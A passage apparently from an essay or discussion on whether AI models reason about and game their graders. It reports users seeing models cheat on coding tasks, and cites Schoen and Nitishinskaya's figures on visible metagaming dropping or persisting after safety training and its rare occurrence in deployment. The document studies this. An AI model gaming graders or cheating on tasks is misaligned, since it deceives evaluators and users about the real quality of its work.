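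A researcher who had worked on the belief experiments objected that models demonstrably adapt to what they think the grader wants, and that users often see them cheat on everyday coding tasks. The essay's writer already accepted the first point and replied that the behaviour depends on context. They still disagree about how much of a deployed model's behaviour is like this. Neither one person's experience nor tests designed to provoke cheating can settle that. Another commenter suggested that realistic training tasks with complicated grading make the grader hard to predict, so the easiest way to score well is to do what the user wants.

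Some reasoning about graders persists in deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that safety training nearly eliminated visible metagaming in one test, from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, but barely reduced it in another, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. They can't yet tell whether the large drop means the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. In real use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies. The model didn't show awareness that it was in real use in any of these cases.
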